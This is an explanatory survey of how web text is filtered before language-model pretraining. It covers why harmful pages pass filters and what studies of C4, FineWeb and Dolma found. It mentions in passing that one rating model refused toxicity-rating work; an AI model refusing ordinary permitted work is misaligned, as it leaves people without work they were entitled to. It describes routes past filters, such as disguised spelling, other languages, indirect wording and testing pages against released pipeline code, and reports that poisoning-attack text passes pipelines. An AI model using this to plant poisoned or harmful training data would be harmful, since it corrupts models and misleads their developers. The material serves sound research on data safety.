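# How harmful text gets past training-data filters through disguised or non-English wording

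## How web text is filtered before training, and how harmful text gets through

Pretraining data filtering means removing unwanted documents from a body of text before a developer trains a language model on it. A language model is a program that learns to predict text. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of its training, and it uses text that is often trillions of words long and mostly taken from the open web. The usual source is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the archive holds around 250 billion pages, with three to five billion added each month.

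Most filtering is meant to remove menus, advertising, gibberish and duplicates, not harmful text. But developers also want to keep out toxic text, meaning text that is abusive, hateful or sexually explicit, or that promotes harm. Some also want to keep out hazardous knowledge, meaning technical information that could help someone cause serious harm, which is often written in neutral scientific language. A harmful document that a filter keeps is called a missed document, or false negative.

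### One page through the pipeline

Take an invented page from a cooking forum, in English, on which two users argue about a recipe and then trade racist insults.

The first check uses only the page's web address. Developers keep a blocklist, a list of words or addresses whose presence causes a document to be removed or examined further, and use it to drop known pornographic, spam and malware sites. Many rely on the public UT1 list, which sorts sites into such categories; a recent example is *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German-first model for mobile phones. A cooking forum is unlikely to be on any such list, so the page goes on to the next check. Address lists can remove very little. In *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the address filter removed 2.3 billion of 252.6 billion documents, or 0.9%. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity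 of the Commons*, point out that address filtering may work against pornography but does not directly address other offensive text. Blocking pornographic sites also reduces LGBTQ+ text and African American English in the corpus.

Next, a program extracts the main text from the page's code and discards menus and boilerplate. A small classifier (a model that scores how well a text fits a category) then estimates the probability that the text is English. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) reports a minimum score of 0.65 for the FineWeb corpus, and the forum page passes. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 40% of Common Crawl documents pass that test, and describes a later corpus built from the other 60%.

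Quality rules come next, and they remove more text than any other step before deduplication. They count words on the page, repeated lines, symbols, and lines that end in punctuation. In *Olmo 3*, the length rules removed 40% of the original pool, the symbol rules 22%, and the repetition rules 12.5%. These rules don't assess meaning, so an exchange of insults in complete sentences looks the same to them as an ordinary conversation.

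The harmful-content filter is the only step that tests what the forum page says, and it is the least standard step. The C4 and Dolma corpora were built with one. Neither the web-processing steps counted in *Olmo 3* nor the steps that Penedo and colleagues list for the final FineWeb include a toxicity classifier. *FLUX* (2026) compared four versions of a pipeline, and two intermediate versions contain a bad-words filter but the final one does not. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), by contrast, describes a pipeline that scores every web document on qualities including safety, factual accuracy and coherence. Whether the insults reach the model can therefore depend on which developer collected the page.

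The last step, deduplication, removes copies. It cut the *Olmo 3* web pool from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion, leaving about one in 26 of the documents in the original crawl. Deduplication affects harm as well as efficiency because repetition increases memorisation. Albalak and colleagues report from earlier experiments that models memorise a passage more when it appears more often in the training data, and that this effect is stronger in larger models.

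The order of filtering steps varies. *CuraWeb* (2026) applies its address list last, after language identification and the removal of exact copies, and the list removes 5.5% of what remains. *Olmo 3* puts the English test near the end because it is slow, and the test removes only 2.4% of the original pool. If about 60% of that pool was not English, as in FineWeb's count, other steps must have removed most of the non-English text, chiefly through quality rules that developers had tuned on English. This is an inference from two sets of counts made on different documents.

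### How a filter reaches a decision

A word blocklist removes a document if a listed word appears in it, or appears often enough. It matches exact words regardless of context, so it also removes legal and medical pages that use them. Arnett and colleagues found many instances of "bitch" in one set of historical newspapers, and every one referred to a dog or another animal.

FastText, the commonest small classifier, weighs all the words instead. Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, describe the calculation, which fits in one expression:

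probability of each category = *f*(*BAx*)

Here *x* records which words the text contains and in what proportion. The table *A* holds a vector, a short list of numbers, for each word, and *Ax* is the average of those vectors over the text. The weights in *B* turn that average into one score per category, and *f* converts the scores into probabilities. Developers set *A* and *B* by training on labelled examples. The method is called "bag of words" because it does not use word order. Adding short word sequences as extra entries recovers some of that order, and pairs of words raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points in the paper's sentiment tests. The method is attractive because it is fast; FastText sorted half a million sentences among 312,000 classes in under a minute.

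This design has two likely weaknesses. First, ten insults in a thousand-word page make up only 1% of the average, so a long harmless page can dilute a short abusive passage. Second, a word with altered spelling has a different entry in the table, or none. Both weaknesses are inferred from the design, since Joulin and colleagues tested it on reviews, news and photo tags, not on abuse.

A transformer classifier computes a vector for each word based on the words around it, combines the vectors into one for the whole passage, and turns that into a score. The same word can therefore affect the score differently in a threat than in a court report. A transformer takes far more computation to run than a FastText classifier, so *Olmo 3* replaced a transformer topic classifier of 140 million parameters with a FastText classifier trained to imitate it.

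The method that takes the most computation is to prompt a large language model to rate each document against written criteria. Rating billions of pages this way would take so much computation that developers usually have the large model label a sample, then train a smaller model on the labels. Penedo and colleagues did this for FineWeb-Edu, a subset chosen for educational value. Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct rated 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. The team used 410,000 of those ratings to train a small scoring layer on top of an existing transformer, and kept pages that scored 3 or more. Scoring the whole corpus took 6,000 hours of processor time on high-end chips.

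The small model in such a scheme learns the large model's judgements, including its mistakes. Large models also differ in their judgements. When Arnett and colleagues had three models rate toxicity, GPT-3.5 tended to score below the human annotators, while Claude 3 Haiku often scored above them and was the most likely to refuse. Llama 3.1's scores agreed well with the annotators'. The human baseline was only 15 passages, so this is weak evidence for ranking the models, but it does show that toxicity ratings depend on which model is used.

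### Recall, precision and threshold

Recall is the share of harmful texts that a filter catches. Precision is the share of removed texts that were harmful. The threshold is the score above which a filter removes a text, and it trades one against the other: a lower threshold catches more harmful pages and usually deletes more harmless ones. (For language and quality filters the direction is reversed, since they keep what scores high.)

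The topic classifier in *Olmo 3* shows that a low-compute classifier can have high precision and still miss many of the pages it should label. On a held-out sample of 20,000 documents, its precision for "Adult Content" was 0.894 and its recall was 0.575. About nine in ten of the pages it labelled as adult were adult, but it put more than two fifths of the adult pages under other topics. The pipeline uses these labels to sort pages and set the proportions of topics, not to filter out harmful text, so the figures do not measure how much adult content reached the model.

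A high recall figure can also be misleading about what gets through. *CORTEX* (2026) reports that FastText's language identifier has a recall of 1.000 for English on a standard benchmark, which means that it missed practically no English text. Recall does not measure how much text in other languages the identifier labelled as English. Precision reflects those errors, but it depends on the mix of documents. A classifier scores better on a benchmark with equal numbers of documents in each language than it would on the web, where a few languages dominate. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo and colleagues describe corpora for small languages in which documents from a larger, related language sometimes make up more than 90% of the data.

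A filter's average recall, the share of harmful documents it catches, can hide poor performance in some languages. Suppose a corpus holds 100 million documents, 90% of them in English, and 2% of the documents in every language are harmful. If a filter catches 80% of the harmful documents in English but only 20% of those in other languages, its overall recall is still 74%.

| | English | Other languages | Total |
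|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 90,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Harmful | 1,800,000 | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Caught | 1,440,000 | 40,000 | 1,480,000 |
| Missed | 360,000 | 160,000 | 520,000 |

The filter's overall recall is 74%, but non-English documents, which make up a tenth of the corpus, account for about 31% of the harmful documents it misses. After filtering, 1.6% of the remaining non-English documents are harmful, compared with 0.4% of the English ones. Precision is also lower for non-English text. If the filter wrongly removes 1% of the harmless documents in each group, 62% of the English documents it removes are harmful, compared with only 29% of the non-English ones.

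The example assumes the developer wants to include the other languages. An English-only pipeline would discard most of those ten million documents before the harmful-content filter ran, so only the ones that passed the language test would still be a problem.

### Three ways through

Disguised text has had its spelling, script or symbols deliberately altered so that people can read it but filters may not recognise it. It defeats exact matching and weakens any classifier trained only on the ordinary form. Scanning errors can have a similar effect by accident. Arnett and colleagues, who work with old books and newspapers scanned by libraries, cite earlier tests in which these errors made toxicity classification less accurate. Heavy disguise could also cause a page to be filtered out, since quality rules remove pages with too many symbols. The *Olmo 3* counts do not separate disguised pages from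 price lists and broken code, so they do not show how often this happens.

Harmful text in other languages can get through when the harmful-content filter covers mainly English. Multilingual corpora include such languages by design, and English corpora can pick them up from pages that mix languages, because, as Albalak and colleagues note, language classifiers struggle with documents that switch languages several times. If the classifier has no label for a language, text in that language is either dropped or labeled as another language. Any word list chosen by that label would then be the wrong one.

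Indirect wording expresses harmful meaning without blocklisted words, through code words, insinuation or neutral phrasing. Arnett and colleagues account for this in their rating scale, where a text that only implies a biased belief scores 1 and a text that overtly promotes hatred scores 3. They also had annotators ignore slurs, so that the ratings would reflect a passage's meaning rather than its vocabulary.

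Hazardous knowledge takes this last route without anyone disguising it. Toxic text is often recognizable by its words or tone unless a writer hides them, but a laboratory protocol contains no insults, sits on a respectable site and passes every quality rule. Pipelines even favour similar material. Academic PDFs make up 13.6% of the *Olmo 3* pretraining mix, and the developers gave science and technology a much larger share of the web text than it has naturally. They also repeat the highest-quality pages up to seven times. None of this shows that dangerous protocols are in the mix, but a filter for abuse would not catch them if they were.

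Most harmful text that gets past training filters was not written to evade them. People disguise words to get past a website's moderators, use code words among friends and write in the language they speak. Much of the text is also too old to have been written with training filters in mind. The *Olmo 3* crawls begin in 2013, and most of the texts that Arnett and colleagues set out to filter are from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Their classifier had trouble with capital letters, scanning noise and words such as "fear" and "army". Deliberate evasion is still possible, because anyone can publish a web page, and Penedo and colleagues release their pipeline code, so a determined author could test a page against it and revise the page until it passed before posting. Results on accidental misses may not apply to such an author.

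### Did it pass, was it learned, can a prompt bring it out?

Evidence about missed documents has to answer three separate questions, and a yes to one does not settle the next.

Researchers can check whether a text passed the filter without training a model, either by auditing the finished data or by testing the filter on labelled examples.

Finding out whether a model learned from harmful text that got past a filter requires a training experiment, ideally with two models that differ only in their data. In an indirect example, a model trained on the full FineWeb corpus was generally better at predicting text from 4chan, Gab and "manosphere" sites than one trained on the educational subset. The filter affected what the model learned, even though it selected for educational value and not against abuse. A single missed page among billions may have no detectable effect, or it may slightly reinforce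 a pattern the model has already learned from thousands of similar pages.

Ordinary prompting can understate how much harmful text passed the filter, because a trained model may hold information that it does not produce in response. An adversarial prompt, which is designed to elicit output that a model would normally refuse or fail to give, may retrieve that information. A harmful answer also does not prove that a harmful document passed the filter, because a model can assemble the answer from harmless sources or from information in the prompt. Albalak and colleagues describe an experiment by Longpre and colleagues in which filtering out toxic text gave models that wrote less of it but were also worse at recognising it.

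## Harmful pages left in C4 and FineWeb, and what models produce from them

Filtered web corpora still contain toxic pages. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) used a large language model to label one million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. They classed 4.1% of the Common Crawl pages as toxic, compared with 2.1% in C4 and 3.9% in FineWeb. They then gave passages from toxic pages to six language models and measured how often the completed text was toxic.

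The study covers only English, and the team did not test altered spelling. Its evidence is therefore about ordinary English pages, some of which are harmful in indirect ways.

### Safe, topical and toxic

Many moderation tools label text as either safe or toxic. Mendu and colleagues object that this groups an article on suicide prevention with a page that encourages suicide, because the two share much of their vocabulary. They add a middle label, topical, for pages that discuss a harm neutrally, as news reports, research and medical advice do. Safe pages have nothing to do with the harms on their list, and toxic pages promote a harm or help someone carry it out.

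Each page gets a separate label for each of five harms: hate and violence, ideological harm (misinformation, conspiracy theories and radicalisation), sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm (suicide, eating disorders and drug abuse). An IBM page explaining ethical hacking is topical under illegal activities, for instance, while a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is toxic. The definition of toxic is wide enough to include a politely worded page of false health claims.

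The labels come from OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni, prompted with the Topical and Toxic Prompt (TTP). The prompt contains the definitions, some worked examples, and an instruction to reason before answering.

To check TTP, the team needed pages that people had labelled. A random sample would have contained very few toxic pages, so the team ran a different, deliberately over-inclusive prompt on a million random Common Crawl pages to pick out anything remotely connected to the five harms. From the roughly 50,000 pages that remained, they drew a sample spread across topics, then added some unrelated pages for a total of 491. Two in-house specialists labelled each page independently and then discussed their disagreements. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

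On these pages, TTP had a recall of 0.79 and a precision of 0.87. Perspective API, a widely used service that scores comments for toxicity, had a recall of 0.51 and a precision of 0.80. The team split each page into 500-character pieces and used the highest score, so dilution by harmless text does not explain Perspective's lower recall. But its developers trained it mainly on hate, sexual content and bias, so some of its misses must come from harms it wasn't designed to detect.

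The recall of 0.79 depends on using the prompt with GPT-4 Omni. The same prompt had a recall of 0.55 with Gemini 2 Flash, 0.23 with Gemma 2 27B, and 0.03 with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1. Mendu and colleagues had tuned the wording for GPT-4 Omni. They also refined it to improve its results on the hand-labelled set, which may inflate the score even though they mention a separate development portion.

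A larger problem for studying indirect wording is that both prompts ran on the same model, GPT-4 Omni. If it did not recognise a code word, the page probably never reached the 50,000 candidates, so no specialist saw it. The over-inclusive prompt did catch all of about 200 test pages, but the team had found those pages by typing the harmful topics into search engines, which favours pages that name their subject plainly. TTP's recall on coded or insinuating text is probably lower than 0.79, but there is no way to tell from the study how much lower.

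### What the filters left behind

For each harm, the table gives the share of pages in each corpus that TTP labelled toxic. The last row gives the total for topical pages.

| | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
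| Toxic under any harm | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Topical under any harm | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The five harms add up to more than the toxic total because some pages are toxic under several of them.

FineWeb's small improvement on the raw crawl comes entirely from a reduction in toxic sexual content. Excluding pages with a toxic sexual label, 1.9% of Common Crawl is toxic, compared with 1.6% of C4 and 3.0% of FineWeb. For the other harms combined, FineWeb therefore has a higher share of toxic pages than the unfiltered crawl.

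The figures are shares of the pages left after filtering, so they don't show that FineWeb's filters favour toxic text. Quality rules delete enormous numbers of harmless pages, and a pipeline that removed half the harmless pages and none of the toxic ones would almost double the toxic share. Mendu and colleagues sorted the pages by subject and found more shopping sites in Common Crawl and more news, health, law and social topics in the two filtered corpora. That would help explain why the topical share is three times as high in FineWeb as in the raw crawl.

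The team gives a different explanation for the toxic shares, writing that C4 and FineWeb have less toxic text because both remove pages with hateful and sexual keywords. They take the toxic pages that remain as evidence of the limits of keyword filtering. This fits C4, whose developers dropped any page containing a word from a public list of obscene terms, but it does not fit FineWeb. Penedo and colleagues borrowed rules from C4, but the ones they list deal with very short pages, placeholder text, curly brackets, cookie notices and the like, and do not include the word list. They write in FineWeb's datasheet that they tried to reduce sexual and toxic content by filtering web addresses, and they acknowledge that a significant number of arguably toxic documents remain. FineWeb's 3.9% is therefore evidence of what gets past an address blocklist and a set of quality rules, not of what gets past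 keyword filters.

C4's word list may partly explain why it has less sexual content than FineWeb (0.5% against 0.9%) and much less self-inflicted harm (0.4% against 1.6%). The comparison is loose, because C4 comes from a single crawl in 2019 and FineWeb from 96 crawls between 2013 and 2024, and the two teams applied different quality rules. A proper test would run both filters on the same pages.

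The sexual content left after filtering was also less explicit. In Common Crawl, explicit pornography apparently made up 78% of the toxic sexual pages. In C4 and FineWeb, 52% was what the team calls subtler material, such as racy descriptions that sexualise people. This comparison is the study's closest measure of indirect wording. One would expect this result if address lists and word lists remove the plainest pornography first and leave the pages that imply more than they state.

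These shares are rough estimates. If TTP wrongly labelled one harmless page in a hundred as toxic, those errors alone would add about one percentage point, which is a quarter of the FineWeb figure and nearly half of the C4 figure. The hand-labelled pages can't establish the real error rate on ordinary web text, because the team chose so many of them for being close to a harmful topic. FineWeb's largest category, self-inflicted harm, is also doubtful. TTP's precision for it on the hand-labelled set was only 0.59, so the specialists disagreed with about two in five of its toxic labels (and only 12 of the 491 pages were toxic in this category). Harmful pages that TTP missed would make the estimates too low. The data support little more than "a few per cent", and the difference between FineWeb (3.9%) and the raw crawl (4.1%) is too small to show which has the larger share of harmful pages.

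### A small classifier trained on TTP's labels

The team then trained a smaller classifier, HarmFormer, to imitate TTP at lower cost. They used about 258,000 of the three million labelled pages, leaving out most of the safe ones to balance the classes. HarmFormer is a 149-million-parameter version of Longformer, a transformer designed for long documents. It reads up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, or roughly 750 English words. It has five outputs, one for each harm, and each classifies the text as safe, topical or toxic.

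HarmFormer's reported F1 score for toxic pages is 0.85. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, and HarmFormer scored 0.85, with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.81. But the test treated TTP's labels as correct, including its mistakes, so the score shows only that HarmFormer agrees well with TTP. Since TTP misses about a fifth of the toxic pages that the specialists found, HarmFormer's agreement with people could be quite different. The balanced test set also inflates HarmFormer's precision.

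OpenAI's set of 1,680 short texts for testing moderation tools, 522 of them toxic, provides a better check because TTP did not produce the labels. On these texts, HarmFormer had a recall of 0.84 and a precision of 0.64, so more than a third of what it flagged was harmless by OpenAI's labels. TTP did better on both measures (0.91 and 0.72), and Perspective was again more precise but missed more, with a recall of 0.55. It is reassuring that HarmFormer works on these texts at all, but they represent a web crawl poorly because they are sentences rather than web pages. They cover sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, but not misinformation or crime.

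Hate and violence is HarmFormer's weakest category, with a recall of 0.44 and a precision of 0.59, compared with 0.88 and 0.92 for sexual content. These figures again measure agreement with TTP, which caught only 61% of the hand-labelled pages that the specialists considered toxic hate and violence. Multiplying the two recall figures suggests that HarmFormer would catch roughly 27% of such pages. This is only an illustration, because the two test sets contain different pages and HarmFormer would presumably also catch a few that TTP missed.

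Mendu and colleagues attribute the weakness to pages that report on harmful speech. A news article about a politician's racist speech may quote at length sentences that would be toxic on a page whose writer endorsed them. Most of HarmFormer's false alarms were such pages, and the team suspects that TTP's own errors on them carried over into the training labels.

That explains the low precision well, but it is less clear why it would cause so many misses. A classifier that has learned to treat quoted hatred as acceptable may also accept a page that promotes hatred under the guise of reporting, for example by listing crimes committed by one ethnic group. Such a page would be a good example of indirect wording, but the team gives no count of them, so this is a guess.

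### Completing passages from the web

In the second half of the study, Mendu and colleagues examined what models write, using a test called HAVOC (Harmful Abstractions and Violations in Open Completions) that they built from 10,376 passages in the pages TTP had labelled. They used one prompt to extract a few sentences connected to a harm, and another to choose a cut where a continuation seemed most likely to turn toxic. The part before the cut became the opening for models to continue.

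Six base models, which had been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests, then continued each opening. The models were Google's Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters), Meta's Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion) and Mistral v0.3 (7 billion). Each generated 200 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. TTP labelled the opening alone, then the opening and continuation together.

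The team calls a toxic result a leak and classifies leaks by the opening that came before them. A provocative leak follows a toxic opening, a passive leak follows a safe or topical one, and a neutral leak follows a safe one. Averaged over the six models, the provocative rate was 76%, the passive rate about 12% and the neutral rate just under 10%. The overall rate was 26.7%.

The overall rate depends heavily on how many of the openings are toxic. If the passive rate covers every opening that was not toxic, as the definition implies, about 23% of the openings were toxic. If half had been toxic, the same six models would have had an overall rate of 44%.

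The 76% figure looks more alarming than it is because TTP labelled the opening and the continuation together, and the opening was already toxic. A model that added 200 tokens of harmless filler could still be counted as leaking. The continuation did sometimes change the label. In one case, the opening suggested pranking a man by sending him a photo of a fake pregnancy test and copying in his girlfriend. The model continued with a warning about the damage this could do, and the response counted as topical. Even so, the figure doesn't show that models write toxic text 76% of the time when provoked.

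The passive rate is better evidence because it counts continuations that turned an acceptable passage into a toxic one. It was highest for self-inflicted harm (14.8%) and ideological harm (13.7%), and lowest for hate and violence (7.3%). However, text labelled toxic can be quite mild. One opening said that until recently only manufacturers had studied microwave ovens, and that they had an interest in telling a positive story. A Gemma model added that the manufacturers were not interested in the ovens' negative effects on food and health, and TTP labelled this toxic. TTP's false alarms would also raise the passive rate. The team doesn't report how often the original web pages continued in a toxic way from the same point, a baseline that matters because a base model's task is to predict how such pages continue.

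None of this shows that a page missed by a filter caused a particular output. As Penedo and colleagues point out, the pretraining data for leading open models such as Llama 3 is not public, so nobody outside the companies can check whether these models were trained on the pages in HAVOC. A model could also have produced the sentence about microwaves by combining information from harmless pages. Mendu and colleagues did not train a model on filtered data for comparison, and they leave that experiment for future work.

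They suggest that cleaner data would help, citing the similar rates at which all six models leaked, but that similarity seems to me the wrong kind of evidence.

It would fit equally well with six models that simply continue any text the way it began, whatever their developers had filtered out.

### Searching a whole corpus

Checking whether a particular page or phrase is in the corpus requires a search index, which records which documents contain each word. A sample of a million pages can only estimate the share of harmful pages. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, indexed the German, French, Italian and Swiss German parts of FineWeb2, about 1.5 terabytes of text, and began indexing a part of FineWeb-Edu. Most searches took a fraction of a second.

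Their index offers fuzzy search, which tolerates one or two changed letters and so could find some disguised words, but it also matches unrelated words with similar spelling. In the small Swiss German index, searches for terms from a dictionary of slurs and insults returned an average of 15 hits with exact matching and 520 with fuzzy matching. The team did not count how many of the extra hits were disguised insults. Fuzzy search was also much slower, averaging about 3.5 seconds per query in German.

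Search, like HarmFormer, has trouble telling harmful pages from pages that report on harmful content. When the team searched the FineWeb-Edu sample for "vaccines cause autism", the top results included a page claiming that Japanese data proved the link, a parenting site explaining that there is clear evidence against it, and news of a court ruling. Because the index only matches the phrase, a person or a classifier still has to judge how the phrase is used on each page.

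A few months later, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, extended the method to 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used to train Apertus, an open Swiss language model. Most of the indexed text comes from FineWeb-Edu and FineWeb2. The obscene-word list that C4's developers used matched 661.6 million English documents, but the three most common matches were "sex", "sexual" and "sexually". Filtering out every document with these words would also remove most medical and educational text about sex. In French, three words accounted for 189.6 million hits, including the vulgar verb "péter". The index ignores accents and capital letters, so that count presumably includes the name "Peter".

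The same team searched for 17 chemicals from a book on chemical warfare agents. Most hits were for common substances such as glycerine and nitric acid. But rare terms with no obvious use outside chemical weapons also appeared in substantial numbers in languages other than English, and the team concludes that filtering has to cover those languages. Such counts don't show whether the documents contain usable instructions, or which languages have the worst problem. Kabyle, a Berber language of Algeria, had only about 100 documents with a listed obscenity, but the list has only 22 Kabyle terms, compared with 403 English ones, and there is far less Kabyle text to search.

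*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) searched FineWeb for pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps AI crawlers in a maze of computer-generated nonsense. Common Crawl had captured 36 of the maze pages in two of its crawls. The researchers scanned the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls and found one of them, a string of grammatical fragments about the Red Sox, the Dutch and Las Vegas. FineWeb's language filter had scored it as English with a confidence of 0.985. One page in 36 is close to the 3.0% the researchers had predicted by running their own copy of the pipeline on archived maze pages. They also found that text from published poisoning attacks, written to corrupt a model's training, passed their copies of such pipelines about as often as clean text of the same kind.

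## Word lists and small classifiers: the filters of C4 and Dolma

Few developers publish the filters they use against harmful text. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and found that most did not include the scripts needed to repeat the filtering. Recent reports tend to describe the filtering only in general terms. C4 and Dolma are exceptions, so other researchers have been able to test what their filters remove and keep. C4's developers used a word list, and Dolma's trained two FastText classifiers.

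### C4's word list

C4's developers took the crawl for April 2019 and dropped every page, however long, that contained even one entry from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), the list was first used to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. False alarms matter little in autocomplete, because a user hardly notices a missing suggestion, but in a training filter each one can delete a whole page.

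Dodge and colleagues published a version of C4 without the word-list filter to see what the list had removed. This version has 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens, compared with 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens in C4. The list removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, so removed pages were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed. A rule that removes a page for a single listed word would have this effect, since a long page has more chances to contain one.

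The team then sorted a random 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 of the clusters, holding 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, health, law and politics. Documents in the other 69% could still be harmful, because the clusters only show what the pages were about, and a racist political page would be in a political cluster.

Dodge and colleagues estimated that the list also removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. They used a model trained on tweets to guess each document's dialect. The list was also more likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation than documents that mentioned race or ethnicity. The team read 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and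 36% of those mentioning "gay" were non-offensive or non-sexual. Several discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

Dodge and colleagues point out that people can write hateful and lewd text without any listed word, for example through innuendo, and they recommend against using blocklists to filter web corpora. They did not count the harmful pages that passed the filter. If the filter worked as described, no page left in C4 contains a listed word, so the toxic pages that Mendu and colleagues found there must use unlisted words or altered spellings.

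### Dolma's classifiers and their threshold

Dolma is a three-trillion-token English corpus from the Allen Institute for AI. In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) describe training two FastText classifiers on the Jigsaw Toxic Comments dataset, which contains forum comments with labels such as "threat", "insult", "obscene" and "identity hate". The positive examples were all labeled comments except those labeled only "obscene" for the "hate" classifier, and all comments labeled "obscene" for the "NSFW" classifier. The "NSFW" classifier learned to detect toxic comments on sexual or obscene topics, and Soldaini and colleagues warn that it does not cover sexual content in general.

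The classifiers score one sentence at a time, and the pipeline deletes any sentence that scores above the threshold and keeps the rest of the page. This avoids two of the problems described so far, because a long harmless page can't dilute a short insult and one bad word doesn't get the whole page removed. The likely drawback is lost context. A sentence that is hateful only in light of the one before it is scored without that context, and deleting the crudest lines of an abusive exchange may leave the milder ones behind.

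Soldaini and colleagues tested two thresholds by training models of 1.2 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens of the filtered text.

| Threshold | Text removed | Scores on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.5–7.3% | generally lower |
| 0.0004 | 29.1–34.9% | generally higher |

The stricter filter generally gave better models, but the team chose the looser threshold of 0.4 because they wanted at least two trillion tokens. Their filters for quality, toxicity and duplicates removed largely different text, so each one reduced the total further. They write that later versions of Dolma would start from more of the crawl and use stricter thresholds.

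The tests covered question answering and common sense, so they don't show which threshold produces the less toxic model. Most sentences score close to 0 or close to 1. A score of 0.001 means the classifier rates a sentence as almost certainly harmless, so a filter that deletes a third of the web at that threshold must be deleting mostly ordinary sentences. It may have helped by removing chatty text that resembles forum comments, although the experiment doesn't test that explanation. Roughly a quarter of the text scored between the two thresholds and stayed in Dolma, and nobody knows how much of it was harmful.

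The team also checked for dialect bias by running the classifier on comments from Reddit forums devoted to particular countries. The share of comments marked as toxic differed by less than five percentage points between any two countries. Because the test compared national varieties of English, it doesn't show how the classifier treats African American English, one of the dialects that C4's list removed most often.

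### Seven filters on the same text

Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on the same samples of English web pages, looking only at sentences that named a person they could identify. C4's word list removed 1.6% to 4.2% of these mentions, depending on the person's gender and origin. A list of slurs from the Hatebase database removed less than 1%, as did each of three classifiers: Dolma's FastText model, Perspective API and profanity-check, which the Pile, an earlier corpus, had used.

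The most common matches show how little you can tell about a sentence from one word. "Dick" was among the top five for C4's list, and since every sentence named somebody, some of those matches presumably referred to men called Dick. The top five for the Hatebase list included "slave" and "married to".

The classifiers often disagreed about which sentences were harmful. FastText flagged 2,649 sentences and profanity-check flagged 2,155, but profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText did. Perspective flagged just 459, partly because Stranisci and Hardmeier counted only scores of 0.8 or more. Without human labels, there is no way to tell which classifier was right, but a developer who switches classifiers will let different sentences through.

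The remaining two filters were quality classifiers, which keep text that resembles either Wikipedia or OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The Wikipedia classifier kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of those that another filter had flagged as harmful (93.5% in the paper's text, but 90.5% in its table). The OpenWebText classifier kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. Each classifier kept a larger share of flagged sentences than of all sentences, and the OpenWebText classifier raised the flagged sentences' share of the remaining text by about a quarter. FineWeb shows a similar pattern, although its quality rules work differently.

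### What four filters missed, according to three guardrails

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026), a follow-up audit, compared filters with guardrail models, the classifiers that check prompts and answers while a model is in use. The audit ran four filters on English sentences from Common Crawl that mentioned a gender or a region of origin: C4's list, the Hatebase list, Dolma's classifier, and HateBERT, a transformer trained further on posts from communities that Reddit had banned for abuse. The guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, an academic model. Each has about eight billion parameters and can therefore take far more context into account than a word list.

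Between them, the filters flagged 72,659 sentences. The team also took 257,210 unflagged sentences from the same pages, and each guardrail labelled between 3,921 and 10,800 of these (1.5% to 4.2%) as unsafe.

Most of these sentences are weak evidence of failure, because they concern harms that the filters were not meant to detect. More than two thirds of Llama Guard's labels were for intellectual property or privacy. Qwen3Guard's most common categories were non-violent crime and politically sensitive topics. MD-Judge's results are more relevant, because it put 2,948 sentences under "representation and toxicity", a category that three of the four filters do target. HateBERT did little to reduce that number. It flagged only about one in a thousand of the sentences that mentioned men and that at least one filter had flagged.

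Some of the sentences that passed all four filters were worded indirectly, so their meaning didn't depend on a slur or an explicit term. One advertised sexual webcam shows, and another accused the Democratic Party of using asylum as a cover for bringing in future voters. All three guardrails labelled both sentences unsafe.

Two linguistics students read 500 sentences from the audit and decided whether they would remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of deleting it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. They gave the loss of political viewpoints as a reason for keeping 54 sentences, including the one about asylum, and the loss of practical information as a reason for keeping another 76. One of the 76 described how doctors examine warts. Dolma's classifier had flagged it, perhaps because of words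 such as "scrape" and "blood".

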